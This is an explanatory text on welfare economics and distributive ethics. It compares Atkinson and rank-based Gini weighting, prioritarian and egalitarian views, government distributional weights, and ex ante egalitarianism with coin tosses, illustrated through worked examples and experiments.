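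Atkinson's formula also depends on where the wellbeing scale has its zero, unlike the expected-total rule. If we add 100 to every figure in the ten-person case, each person's gain or loss stays the same, and so does the expected-total rule's verdict. But with an ε of 2, Atkinson's formula now favours the plan, with an EDE of 115.4 against 110 without it, because 108 and 300 are much closer in proportion than 8 and 200. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore be able to say what a wellbeing of zero is. The position of zero matters most for people near it, because for any ε of 1 or more, one person at zero makes the whole group's EDE zero.

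Giving priority to the worse off also requires a measure of a gain's size that doesn't depend on its importance, because it treats gains of equal size as differing in importance. Greaves's doubts about whether "twice the wellbeing" has a settled meaning therefore count against this priority as well as for Harsanyi. If we use people's choices between gambles to define the units, φ needs a separate moral defence, since those choices concern only what is good for the person choosing.

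### Weights that depend on rank

Atkinson's weights depend on how well off a person is, whereas the weights in a generalised Gini rule depend on the person's rank. The planner ranks everyone from worst off to best off, multiplies each person's level by the fixed weight for their rank, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1, and better-off people never get a larger weight than worse-off people.

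For ten people, the ordinary Gini coefficient implies weights of 0.19 for the worst off, 0.17 for the next, and so on down to 0.01 for the best off. With these weights, the named-winner plan is worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 8 = 9.92, slightly less than 10. A cautious person with r(p) = p² would value the lottery the same, because both calculations give the top result a weight of 0.1². In general, a rank-based planner accepts the plan only if the best-off person's weight is above 1/96, or about 1.04%.

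Maximin is the extreme Gini rule, with a weight of 1 on the worst off and 0 on everyone else. Under any Gini rule that gives the best-off person some weight, a large enough prize makes the plan acceptable. With the ordinary Gini weights, the prize must be above 208, while an Atkinson planner with ε = 2 would reject the plan however large the prize.

A rank-based choice can depend on someone it doesn't affect, as in McCarthy and colleagues' example of four people. Suppose instead that there are three people, and a planner can give 3 units to Ann, who has 10, or 5.5 units to Bob, who has 20. Carol gets nothing either way. The Gini weights, from worst off to best off, are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

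- If Carol has 15, Bob is the best off. Ann's gain is worth 15/9 and Bob's 5.5/9, so the planner helps Ann.
- If Carol has 30, Bob is in the middle. Ann's gain is still worth 15/9, but Bob's is now worth 16.5/9, so the planner helps Bob.

With Atkinson's formula and ε = 1, the planner helps Ann in both cases, because Carol's φ is the same under both options and cancels out.

### Priority or equality?

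Prioritarians and egalitarians disagree about whether Carol's level should matter. Prioritarians, as the philosopher Derek Parfit defined them in the 1990s, think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Egalitarians think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, so they have to compare people. A sum of φ suits the prioritarian view, and rank-based weights suit the egalitarian one.

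Parfit used the distinction to avoid what he called the levelling-down objection. Suppose the plan has gone ahead, and an accident then reduces Person 1 from 200 to 8. The accident benefits nobody, but it replaces great inequality with perfect equality, so someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that it made things better in one respect. Many people find this absurd. A prioritarian doesn't have to say it, because the accident only makes one person worse off.

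Egalitarians can reply that an outcome can be better in one respect without being better overall. Most of them care about wellbeing as well as equality, and the accident isn't an improvement under any of the rules discussed here. Under the Gini weights, for example, it lowers the value of the outcome from 9.92 to 8.

The philosopher Larry Temkin replies more boldly that the objection relies on a false principle, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. If the wicked flourish while the good suffer, he argues, we may think this is bad in some way even if changing it would benefit no one. Someone who agrees with him about this case cannot use the principle to argue against equality.

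The objection is also harder for prioritarians to avoid than it looks. The EDE equals the average multiplied by 1 minus Atkinson's index. At ε = 1, the accident reduces the average from 27.2 to 8, but it also reduces the index from 0.59 to zero, which improves the second factor. A prioritarian can reply that this only rearranges the formula, and that they care about the sum of φ. But an egalitarian could adopt the same ranking and describe it as a concern for the average and for equality. When outcomes are certain, the two may therefore agree about every choice while disagreeing about the reasons. Risk adds further disagreements, because the planner must decide whether to apply φ to people's chances or to their results.

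### What people choose

Nobody can observe ε directly, so researchers infer it from choices. One method comes from the economist Arthur Okun, who in 1975 imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak away before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the transfer is small and the richer person has four times the poorer person's income. Someone who would accept a leak of up to half gives the poorer person's pound twice the weight, which implies an ε of 0.5. Accepting a leak of up to three quarters implies an ε of 1, and up to fifteen sixteenths an ε of 2.

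This exponent describes attitudes to income, so it combines both reasons for favouring the poor. If wellbeing is the square root of money, for example, an answer of 0.75 implies an ε of only 0.5 for wellbeing. Ann's pound got its weight of 2.8 from these same two square roots. A planner who applied 0.75 to wellbeing would give the worse off more priority than people want.

In laboratory experiments that began in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The main options were to maximize the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between the top and bottom incomes. The students didn't know which income they would get. Once a group had agreed, a random draw assigned each member an income class, and the experimenters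 paid them accordingly.

Many groups chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and Rawls's maximin had very little support. A minimum doesn't correspond to any single ε. For the ten people, a minimum of 8 or less permits the plan and a minimum of 9 rules it out.

The experiments are evidence against the claim that people in such a position would choose maximin. They are weaker evidence about how much priority the worse off should have, because a student who doesn't know their own place may want a minimum as insurance for themselves, and because the payments were in money. Other experiments, which test whether equal chances can make unequal results fair, separate some of these motives.

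### The weights that governments use

Some governments have published an exponent for use in official decisions. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to assessing public spending, lets analysts give more weight to gains for poorer households. The weight for a group is

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. A pound counts about 2.5 times for a group with half the median income and about 0.4 times for a group with double the median. Analysts must show the unweighted results next to the weighted ones.

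The 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly money becomes less useful as income rises, based on a review of international evidence. It therefore reflects the first reason and is compatible with maximising total wellbeing. Consistent with this, the guide discounts future gains in health and life at a lower rate than other benefits, because an extra year of life, unlike an extra pound, doesn't become less valuable as people grow richer.

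For comparing present and future benefits, the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets the figure at 1.0, compared with the government's other estimate of 1.3. Someone who mistook these numbers for ε would accept the named-winner plan at 1.0 and reject it at 1.3.

The British figures may also change. The Treasury commissioned an independent study, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which examines both the estimate and the weights and uses 1.25 for its main results on catastrophic risk. The Treasury has published its response on its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* page (HM Treasury, 2026).

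Weights of this sort work best for small changes. For large, uneven gains, an analyst needs the whole curve that the weights come from. Suppose the figures in the ten-person case were incomes in thousands of pounds. Everyone starts at the median, so weights based on starting incomes are all 1, and the plan shows a net gain of £172,000. But the winner's weight stays at 1 even as their income grows twentyfold. If we use the whole curve, with the same 1.3, the EDE falls from £10,000 to about £9,900 and the plan fails.

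In the United States, federal agencies had similar guidance for little more than a year. The Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to assessing regulations, in November 2023. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists weights based on the usefulness of income among the revision's new options. The formula resembled the British one and used an exponent of 1.4. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that the weights were meant to make a dollar's worth of impact represent the same amount of utility at any income, which is the first reason given above.

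In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, the economist Kip Viscusi argues that weighting property losses can be very inefficient. With an exponent of 1.4, preventing $1 of damage to households at half the median income counts for more than preventing $6 of damage to households at twice the median. A defender could reply that this is inefficient only in dollars, and that the scheme is meant to measure wellbeing instead. That reply works only if 1.4 is roughly correct. If the exponent is too high, the scheme would favour projects that do less good. Viscusi also thinks the weights would cause inequities in protecting people from risks of death. Richer people are willing to pay more to reduce such risks, and the scheme assumed that the lower weights on their money would exactly offset this.

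President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), led to the end of the American weights. OMB withdrew the 2023 circular that February and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The British guide still includes its weights in 2026.

### Should the weight depend on how well off everyone is?

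Atkinson's formula depends only on proportions. If everyone's income doubles, the EDE doubles and the index of inequality stays the same. Echenique and colleagues quote an example from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that challenges this. The agreements that ended the French general strike of 1968 raised all pay by 13%. Labourers on £80 a month got £10 more, and executives on £800 got £100 more. Radicals felt this had greatly increased inequality.

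Echenique and colleagues also give a pair of choices that no single ε can explain. Someone might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to one of $95,000 and one of $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. The same person might prefer incomes of $190,000 and $50,000 to two of $100,000, because nobody would be poor. The incomes in the second choice are double those in the first, so the same threshold for ε, about 0.88, applies to both. The first preference requires an ε above that threshold, and the second an ε below it. This person cares less about inequality when everyone is richer. Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), whom Echenique and colleagues cite, find that people's aversion to inequality declines with income.

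Medical triage seems to go the other way. Hospitals normally treat the sickest first, but in an emergency they may prioritize the patients most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal when allocating scarce ventilators. Echenique and colleagues therefore propose a rule under which a planner's inequality aversion rises with the general level of welfare.

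A simple switch between two rules can contradict itself, as their example of one ventilator and two patients shows. With the numbers from their main illustration, the weaker patient has a 10% chance of survival, the stronger has 50%, and a ventilator doubles either chance. If the stronger patient gets it, the chances are 10% and 100%, which average 55%. If the weaker patient gets it, they are 20% and 50%, which average 35%.

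Suppose the hospital maximises average welfare when welfare is below 40%, which it calls a crisis, and uses maximin otherwise. Whether it assumes a crisis or normal times, its choice contradicts the assumption. If it assumes a crisis, it helps the stronger patient, but average welfare is then 55%, so there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it helps the weaker patient, but under maximin, welfare is the lowest chance, which is 20%, so there is a crisis.

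Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the level of welfare and the weights depend on each other. In their simplest version, the welfare level v of a policy satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average chance + v × lowest chance.

When v is low, the average dominates, and when v is high, the worst-off patient does. Solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

For the two patients, v is 0.38 if the stronger one gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the weaker one does, so the stronger patient gets it. The rule can favour weaker patients when there are fewer of them. The next table shows the rule applied to 100 patients and 50 ventilators, with the same chances of survival.

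| Weaker patients | Who gets ventilators first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | weaker | 67 | 20% | 0.456 |
| 10 | stronger | 71 | 10% | 0.441 |
| 30 | weaker | 51 | 20% | 0.389 |
| 30 | stronger | 63 | 10% | 0.412 |

With ten weaker patients, the rule gives up four expected survivors to double the chances of those ten. With thirty, doing the same would mean twelve fewer expected survivors, so the rule treats the stronger patients first. The rule switches when just under 19% of patients are in the weaker group. With fewer ventilators, it would switch at a lower percentage.

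But a planner whose aversion to inequality never changed could make the same switch. If we always give the average a weight of 0.6 and the lowest chance a weight of 0.4, treating the weaker patients first scores higher with ten of them (0.482 against 0.466) but lower with thirty (0.386 against 0.418). This is because the policy leads to more deaths when there are more weak patients. So the fact that hospitals change their priorities in emergencies is not enough to show that they, or we, care less about inequality in bad times. To show that, we would need a case in which everyone's prospects worsen in the same proportion and the preferred distribution still changes.

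Other emergencies have led governments to give more priority to the worst off. During the financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. When American schools faced shortfalls during the COVID-19 pandemic, federal law restricted cuts in high-poverty schools. Echenique and colleagues therefore also work out the opposite rule, under which inequality aversion rises as welfare falls. In one version, the planner uses maximin until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, then maximises the average. This resembles the guaranteed minimum that many of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. With a threshold of 9, the planner rejects the named-winner plan however large the prize, and with a threshold of 7, the planner accepts it for any prize that raises the average.

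## Is an unequal outcome fair if everyone had an equal chance?

The argument for applying a priority function to people's chances, instead of their results, goes back to Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi's theorem.

In Fleurbaey's version of Diamond's example, Ann and Bob have equally good claims to a prize that cannot be divided. The prize is worth 4 units to whoever gets it, and the other person gets 0. A planner can give the prize to Ann or toss a fair coin for it.

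| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected wellbeing (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Toss a coin | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

The expected total is 4 either way, so the expected-total rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin flip was strictly better because it gives the second person "a fair shake" (quoted in Adler and Sanchirico).

The two options differ only on tails, when the coin gives the prize to Bob instead of Ann, so they are equally good if we accept both impartiality and independence. Diamond accepted independence for a person choosing on their own behalf, who cares only about where they end up, but rejected it for a society, where how the choice is made also matters.

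His objection also applies to egalitarians who look only at results, because one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 whatever happens.

### A rule for chances

Ex ante egalitarianism turns Diamond's objection into a general rule. The planner calculates each person's expected wellbeing, applies the priority function φ to it, and adds the results. We can convert the sum into an EDE as before. With ε = 0.5, giving Ann the prize has an EDE of 1 and tossing the coin has an EDE of 2, so the planner tosses the coin.

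For the ten-person case, with ε = 2, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Version | Expected wellbeing | EDE of the expectations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named winner | 200 for Person 1, 8 for each of the others | 8.85 | reject |
| Lottery | 27.2 for everyone | 27.2 | accept |
| Shared fate | 27.2 for everyone | 27.2 | accept |

Without the plan, the EDE is 10. The choice of ε makes no difference in the lottery and shared-fate versions, because everyone has the same expected wellbeing. Even a planner who cared only about the person with the worst chances would accept both.

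The rule does not require equal chances. Suppose Person 1 has a 95% chance of winning and the other nine share the remaining 5% equally. Each of the nine then has an expected wellbeing of about 9.07, so the plan is a bad bet for them. But the EDE is about 10.02, so a planner with ε = 2 narrowly accepts the plan. Giving each of the nine a very small chance is enough to reverse the verdict from the named-winner version.

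Ex ante egalitarians keep Harsanyi's premise about unanimity but drop his requirement that the planner's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Adler and Sanchirico find this combination uncomfortable, because ex ante egalitarians still use those axioms to work out how good each person's chances are. Ex ante egalitarians therefore need to explain why the independence axiom applies to individuals but not to planners. Diamond's remark about how societies choose is only the start of an explanation.

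### Better beforehand, worse whatever happens

The most serious objection to ex ante egalitarianism is that it can conflict with statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has the better outcome in every possible state. Fleurbaey illustrates the conflict with two climate change scenarios, one in which people near the poles gain and people near the equator suffer, and one in which the reverse happens.

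Suppose two regions each have 10 units of wellbeing, and a change will leave one with 20 and the other with 2. Each region is equally likely to gain, so its expected wellbeing rises to 11, and ex ante egalitarians must welcome the change. But with ε = 2, the EDE afterwards will be only about 3.6, whichever region gains. The planner therefore knows in advance that the result will be far worse than the current 10 by their own standard for judging results.

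The ten-person lottery has the same structure. At ε = 2, every possible outcome is worse than going without the plan, yet the planner accepts the lottery.

Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who knows which state is the true one and ranks outcomes as the planner does. The planner should take this adviser's advice. If one option has the better outcome in every state, the adviser would recommend it whichever state is true, so the planner knows the advice without asking. An ex ante egalitarian ignores this advice, and also has a reason to avoid finding out which region will suffer, since they would reject the change as soon as they knew.

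A defender can reply that the outcomes differ. It may be better that Bob has nothing after a fair toss than that he has nothing because the planner preferred Ann. This reply is reasonable for a prize that somebody hands out, but less convincing for the climate. Nobody gave the two regions their chances to treat them fairly, and it is hard to see why one region's ruin should matter less because the other might have been ruined instead.

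The conflict between dominance and unanimity also arises for non-egalitarians if people may weight risks differently from their probabilities. In *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, Nissan-Rozen gives an example with two people and two equally likely states. The first person judges options by expected wellbeing, and the second is cautious and uses Buchak's risk function r(p) = p².

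| | State 1 | State 2 | Worth to the first | Worth to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0, 2.7 | 7, 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Option B | 1.9, 1.9 | 4.9, 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.65 |

Both people prefer A. But B has the higher total in both states and always divides it equally. Utilitarians and egalitarians who judge by results will agree that B is better, but a planner who respects unanimity must still choose A. This clash disappears if everyone judges options by expected wellbeing, as we assume for the ten people. That assumption doesn't resolve the climate example, which doesn't depend on disagreement about risk.

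### Why not toss again?

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann wins. Before the planner hands over the prize, Ann's expected wellbeing is 4 and Bob's is 0. The planner tossed the coin to avoid this distribution, and another toss would bring both back to 2. If a toss is fair because it equalises expectations, the planner seems to have a reason to keep tossing for ever. Roger Myerson and John Broome raised this problem in the 1980s.

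Adler and Sanchirico show how much wellbeing this could waste. The prize is now worth 100 units, each further toss reduces it by 1 unit, and the planner values a prospect at the total expected wellbeing minus half the gap between Ann's expected wellbeing and Bob's. When Ann has just won, stopping is worth 100 − 50 = 50, while another toss for the remaining 99 units is worth 99. If the planner keeps comparing stopping with one more toss, they will go on until only 2 units are left. A planner who foresaw this would want to commit to stopping after one toss, but would regret the commitment as soon as that toss was over.

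Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that the planner can take the past into account. In their view, the planner should calculate expected wellbeing before the first toss and then keep to the result, because Bob had his chance and a second toss would not make things fairer. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues retell an example from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the boy loses, he points out that by her own reasoning she ought to toss again, and she replies that he has had his chance.

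Most parents would probably agree with her, and her reply does stop the endless tossing. But the verdict then depends on the time from which we judge. Suppose Person 1 is the named winner only because a random draw last year put them at the head of a queue. The plan is acceptable if we judge it from before the draw, when all ten people had the same chance, but not if we judge it from today. If we may go back as far as we like, a great many inequalities will turn out to have begun with equal chances. Ex ante egalitarians therefore need an account of which past chances count, and the formula does not contain one.

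Broome also argued that equal expectations often don't coincide with fair treatment. In an example that Adler and Sanchirico adapt from him, an official could give an item to the shorter of two people, or commission research into their family trees and give it to whichever of them has less Jewish ancestry. Anyone can see who is shorter, but nobody yet knows what the research will find, and both results are equally likely. Choosing by ancestry therefore equalises their expected wellbeing, so ex ante egalitarians must prefer it, though few people would call it the fairer method. The coin seems fair partly because it ignores everything about Ann and Bob, and their expected wellbeing doesn't reflect that.

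### Counting unfairness as a harm

Broome suggested that we could keep the expected-total rule and describe the outcomes more fully. If Bob gets nothing without ever having had a chance, he has suffered an unfairness as well as missing the prize, and his wellbeing should reflect both. Suppose the unfairness costs him 1 unit:

| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
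| Give it to Ann | 4, −1 | 4, −1 | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 |

Tossing the coin is now the better choice under the expected-total rule. This is also consistent with dominance, since tossing the coin gives the better outcome whether it lands heads or tails. A second toss would achieve nothing, because Bob has already had his chance and no longer suffers the unfairness.

The danger is that this move could answer any objection to the rule. If we can add a harm of any size wherever we dislike the rule's answer, the rule becomes uninformative. To avoid this, Broome's followers have to say in advance when a person suffers the harm and roughly how large it is. They can then test their answer on other cases. For example, someone who sets Bob's harm at 1 unit should be willing to toss a coin for a prize worth 3.5 instead of giving Ann the one worth 4, but not for a prize worth 2.5.

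In the ten-person case, the harm of being passed over would have to be very large to change the verdict. With a named winner, the plan raises the total by 172, so the expected-total rule rejects it only if being passed over harms each of the other nine by more than about 19 units. That is over nine times what they lose from the plan itself, and almost twice the wellbeing they started with. Broome's proposal can easily settle a tie like Diamond's, but a fairly modest harm will not outweigh a huge gain for one person.

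It is also debatable whether unfairness is part of wellbeing. Bob might never learn that the planner favoured Ann, and his life would then feel just as it would after losing a fair toss. Adler and Sanchirico think that a concern for fair procedures goes beyond wellbeing, so someone who holds it should say so instead of adjusting the wellbeing scores. Fleurbaey is more sympathetic to adjusting Bob's score, because whether Bob had a chance is a fact about Bob alone, unlike how well he is doing compared with Ann, and so could reasonably count. But Fleurbaey, too, would prefer a theory that deals explicitly with the fairness of lotteries.

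Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about the figures with a different argument. Two people face a choice between 5 units each and a gamble with an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). Suppose both like risk and prefer the gamble. If we respect their unanimous preference, the gamble is better, so at least one of its outcomes must be better than (5, 5). Since its two outcomes are equally good, both must be better than (5, 5). If both people are instead cautious and prefer the safe option, the same reasoning implies that (5, 5) is better than either outcome of the gamble.

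Everyone's final wellbeing is the same in the two stories, but the ranking of the outcomes has reversed. Anyone who wants to keep both dominance and respect for unanimity must therefore let something other than wellbeing affect how good an outcome is. Cibinel finds that such theories either fail to respect the value of wellbeing in some important way or, in choices without any risk, favour some people over others because of their attitudes to risk, which seem irrelevant there.

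### Ann, or the winner?

So far we have assumed that each person has one set of chances. Mahtani questions this in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. The philosopher Gottlob Frege noticed that someone can believe something about the evening star without believing it about the morning star, though both are the planet Venus. Likewise, a planner can assign one person different chances under two descriptions.

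In Mahtani's example, a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 units to either patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. The receptionist says that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. The doctor doesn't know which patient has which surname, and thinks Alice and Belinda are equally likely to be Ms Smith. She can give the full dose to whoever came first, or split it between them.

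| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Treating the first arrival is better for both patients if they are identified by first name, but much worse for one of them if they are identified by surname. Ex ante egalitarianism also gives contradictory answers. With ε = 0.5, splitting the dose has an EDE of 4. Treating the first arrival is better than that by first names, with an EDE of 5, but worse by surnames, with an EDE of 2.5.

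The same problem arises whenever a planner is uncertain about anything, not only people's names. If they haven't seen how a coin landed, for example, they can construct new descriptions such as "Chris if the coin landed heads, and Dom if it landed tails". In the ten-person lottery, "the winner" has an expected wellbeing of 200 and each of the losers has 8. Under these descriptions, the lottery is equivalent to the plan with a named winner, and its EDE at ε = 2 falls from 27.2 to 8.85.

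Mahtani objects that picking out the right descriptions is already a moral choice, and respecting unanimity was appealing because it seemed to need no such choice. She considers two ways to avoid making one. We could say that a plan is better for everyone if this is true under at least one suitable set of descriptions, which is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. Or we could require it to be true under every suitable set, which she thinks is much more promising.

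Under the stricter reading, the shared-fate plan still passes, because everyone gets the same result in each state and so has an expected wellbeing of 27.2 however we describe them. The lottery fails, because it makes nine of the ten people worse off when we describe them as the losers. A planner who adopts this reading can reject the lottery without violating the unanimity principle.

A defender of the lottery might answer that people do not choose under the description "the loser", because beforehand each of the ten can say only "I have a one-in-ten chance". This answer has some force when people know no more about themselves than the planner does. It is weaker in the doctor's case, because Alice presumably knows her own surname. Contractualists who judge a person's complaint by that person's chances also have to choose which description to use.

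### Free of envy before and after

Fair division, the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to share out goods, offers another test of equal chances. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) ask whether an allocation that is envy-free before the outcomes are known is likely to remain so afterwards.

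In their example, two fishers are dividing three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds are well known, and each yields 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored. For each kind of fish separately, it has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds none.

| | Tina expects | Sam expects | Most likely result (Tina, Sam) | Chance of no envy afterwards |
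|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina gets both known grounds, Sam the unexplored one | 10 tons | 10 tons | 10, 0 | 0.99% |
| Each gets a known ground, and Sam also gets the unexplored one | 5 tons | 15 tons | 5, 5 | 99% |

The allocation in the first row is envy-free beforehand, because each fisher expects 10 tons from either share. Afterwards, Sam will envy Tina unless he finds salmon, and Tina will envy Sam if his ground turns out to be full of tuna. The probability that neither envies the other is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In the second row, Tina envies Sam beforehand, but there is a 99% chance that his extra ground contains no tuna, in which case she won't envy him afterwards.

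If we treat tons of tuna as wellbeing, an ex ante egalitarian chooses the allocation that almost always leaves Sam with nothing. The second allocation also has a drawback, which is that when Tina envies Sam, she does so over 1,000 tons, an amount the probability of envy doesn't measure.

Equal expectations are misleading here because all of Sam's expected catch comes from one rare, enormous gain. The conflict can disappear when the risks are less extreme. Igarashi and Oh prove that if catches follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for counting independent events over a period, any allocation that is envy-free beforehand also has the best possible chance of being envy-free afterwards. This holds for any number of fishers if each ground has the same distribution for all of them and the catches are independent. Equal chances are therefore a reasonable guide to equal results when gains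 are moderate and frequent, but a poor one for a prize like the 200 in the ten-person case.

### Experiments on chances and results

Diamond relied on the intuition that the coin is fairer, and economists have tested whether people act on it. In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) brought 152 students into a laboratory and made some of them "dictators". Each dictator had 100 tokens to divide with a passive recipient in each of six tasks. In one task, the tokens were money. In others, they affected the chance of winning a prize, but a given division had the same expected payoffs as in the money task.

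In some of the tasks, only one of the two players could win. A dictator who cares only about final payoffs, and would rather be ahead than behind, should give nothing in these tasks, because the result will be unequal anyway. A dictator who cares only about expected payoffs should give the same amount in every task.

Brock and colleagues concluded that neither final payoffs alone nor chances alone explain how dictators give. Most of the dictators who gave something in the ordinary game could not have been comparing only final payoffs, and those who gave more were also more likely to equalise the chances. But dictators generally gave less when the recipient got only a chance of a payoff. They suggest that people care about both chances and results, which some rules for planners also take into account.

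Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) dispute part of this conclusion in a published comment. They argue that the evidence against a pure concern for chances is weak at best, partly because results in the most relevant tasks did not differ significantly and partly because the argument assumes that the students were neutral about risk. Their criticism does not affect the other half of the conclusion. In their own earlier experiment, a significant share of people also gave away chances at a prize that only one person could win.

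The dictators had their own money at stake, which makes it hard to separate fairness from selfishness. Andreoni and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 702 people to divide lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already allocated ten of the 20 tickets, and the participant allocated the other ten. The family holding the winning ticket received $10. If the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B, for example, a participant could equalise the families' chances by giving two to A and eight to B.

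Most people equalised the chances. In some rounds, the experimenters then told them that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, without saying which, and let them change their allocation. Participants who had seen only the ordinary version until then revised 68.3% of their choices, usually to five tickets each. In 44.3% of decisions across the four main groups, people first equalised the overall chances, then switched to an equal split of the tickets still in play. People did what Machina's mother would do, equalising the chances at the start and then keeping that allocation, in only 17.2% of decisions.

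Someone who always revises this way gives the families unequal chances. In the example, family A wins 80% of the time when the computer's tickets determine the winner and 50% of the time when the participant's do, so its overall chance is 65%.

Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. People might want equal chances overall but fail to stick to their plan, or they might follow a simple rule of evening things up whenever they make a decision. To find out, they let 72 people give up the opportunity to revise. People gave it up 40.6% of the time and kept it 30.2% of the time. But those who had twice switched to an equal split in earlier rounds kept it more than half the time and gave it up only 17% of the time, so they apparently didn't see switching as a failure they needed to prevent.

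The experimenters also asked 46 people in advance what they would want if one of their tickets won. They planned an equal split in 57% of cases, and only 16% of the plans preserved equal chances overall. Both results suggest that most people who switch are following the simple rule.

This makes it harder to use the popularity of coin tosses as evidence for ex ante egalitarianism. Participants liked equal chances before the draw, but many wanted to equalise again once they knew more, which Myerson and Broome thought absurd. Epstein and Segal may still be right to tell planners to stop after one toss, but the participants' choices suggest that many people would ask for another.

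Andreoni and colleagues see the same pattern in health insurance. Before anyone is ill, letting everyone buy cover at a price that reflects their risk may seem fair. When some people who didn't buy it fall ill, voters who were content with equal opportunities may then support requiring insurers to cover existing conditions at an affordable price. Such a rule gives healthy people less reason to buy insurance.

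## Should inequality count when nobody yet knows who will lose?

In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms of the mammograms and follow-up tests modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped some women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use this case in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012) to argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. They think a planner may sometimes choose an option that gives every person lower expected wellbeing.

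### The argument from full information

Their argument uses a simpler example. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make one of two medicines and give it to both boys. On the scale below, perfect sight is worth 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe one 0.65. The two states are equally likely.

| | State 1 (Adam, Bill) | State 2 (Adam, Bill) | Expected wellbeing of each |
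|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825 |

The argument has five steps:

1. If Teresa knew that State 1 was the true one, she should choose the equal medicine. The risky one has a slightly higher total (1.65 against 1.6), but this doesn't justify leaving Bill so much worse off than Adam.
2. If she knew that State 2 was the true one, she should also choose the equal medicine, for Adam's sake.
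3. One of the two states must be true, so Teresa already knows what she would rightly choose if she had full information.
4. Someone who knows that they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way now. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call this the Principle of Full Information.
5. Teresa should therefore choose the equal medicine, although the risky one is better for both boys in expectation.

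The fourth step is a form of statewise dominance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also explain why Teresa may overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose each boy has a guardian who cares only about him. Both guardians favour the risky medicine, but only because neither knows which state is true. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly and his guardian didn't, she could hardly defend the risky medicine by pointing to the guardian's consent. If she didn't know but could easily find out, she should. She can already work out that fully informed guardians would disagree, and that she would then side with the boy who stood to lose.

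The argument depends mostly on its first step, that Teresa would choose the equal medicine if she knew who would lose. With Atkinson's formula and these figures, she chooses it in State 1 only if her ε is above about 1.3. With an ε of 1, she would choose the risky medicine even if she knew who would lose, and by the same reasoning she should choose it now. The argument therefore cannot persuade a utilitarian to care about inequality. It is aimed at people who would object to an unequal result if they knew who would lose, but who drop the objection when they don't.

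Ex ante egalitarians take this position on the ten-person lottery. The planner already knows the pattern of results and lacks only the winner's name, which makes no difference to an impartial planner. With an ε of 2, the planner would reject the plan after learning who the winner was, whoever it was, and so should reject it now. All ten people support the lottery, but nine of them do so only because they don't know that they will lose.

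A defender of equal chances can accept the Principle of Full Information and still choose the lottery if, as Broome suggested, they count the chances people had as part of the outcome. Teresa must then compare an outcome where both boys are considerably impaired with one where one boy sees perfectly and the other is severely impaired but had an equal chance of perfect sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open which is better. They ask only that Teresa make this comparison instead of treating the boys' higher expected wellbeing as decisive.

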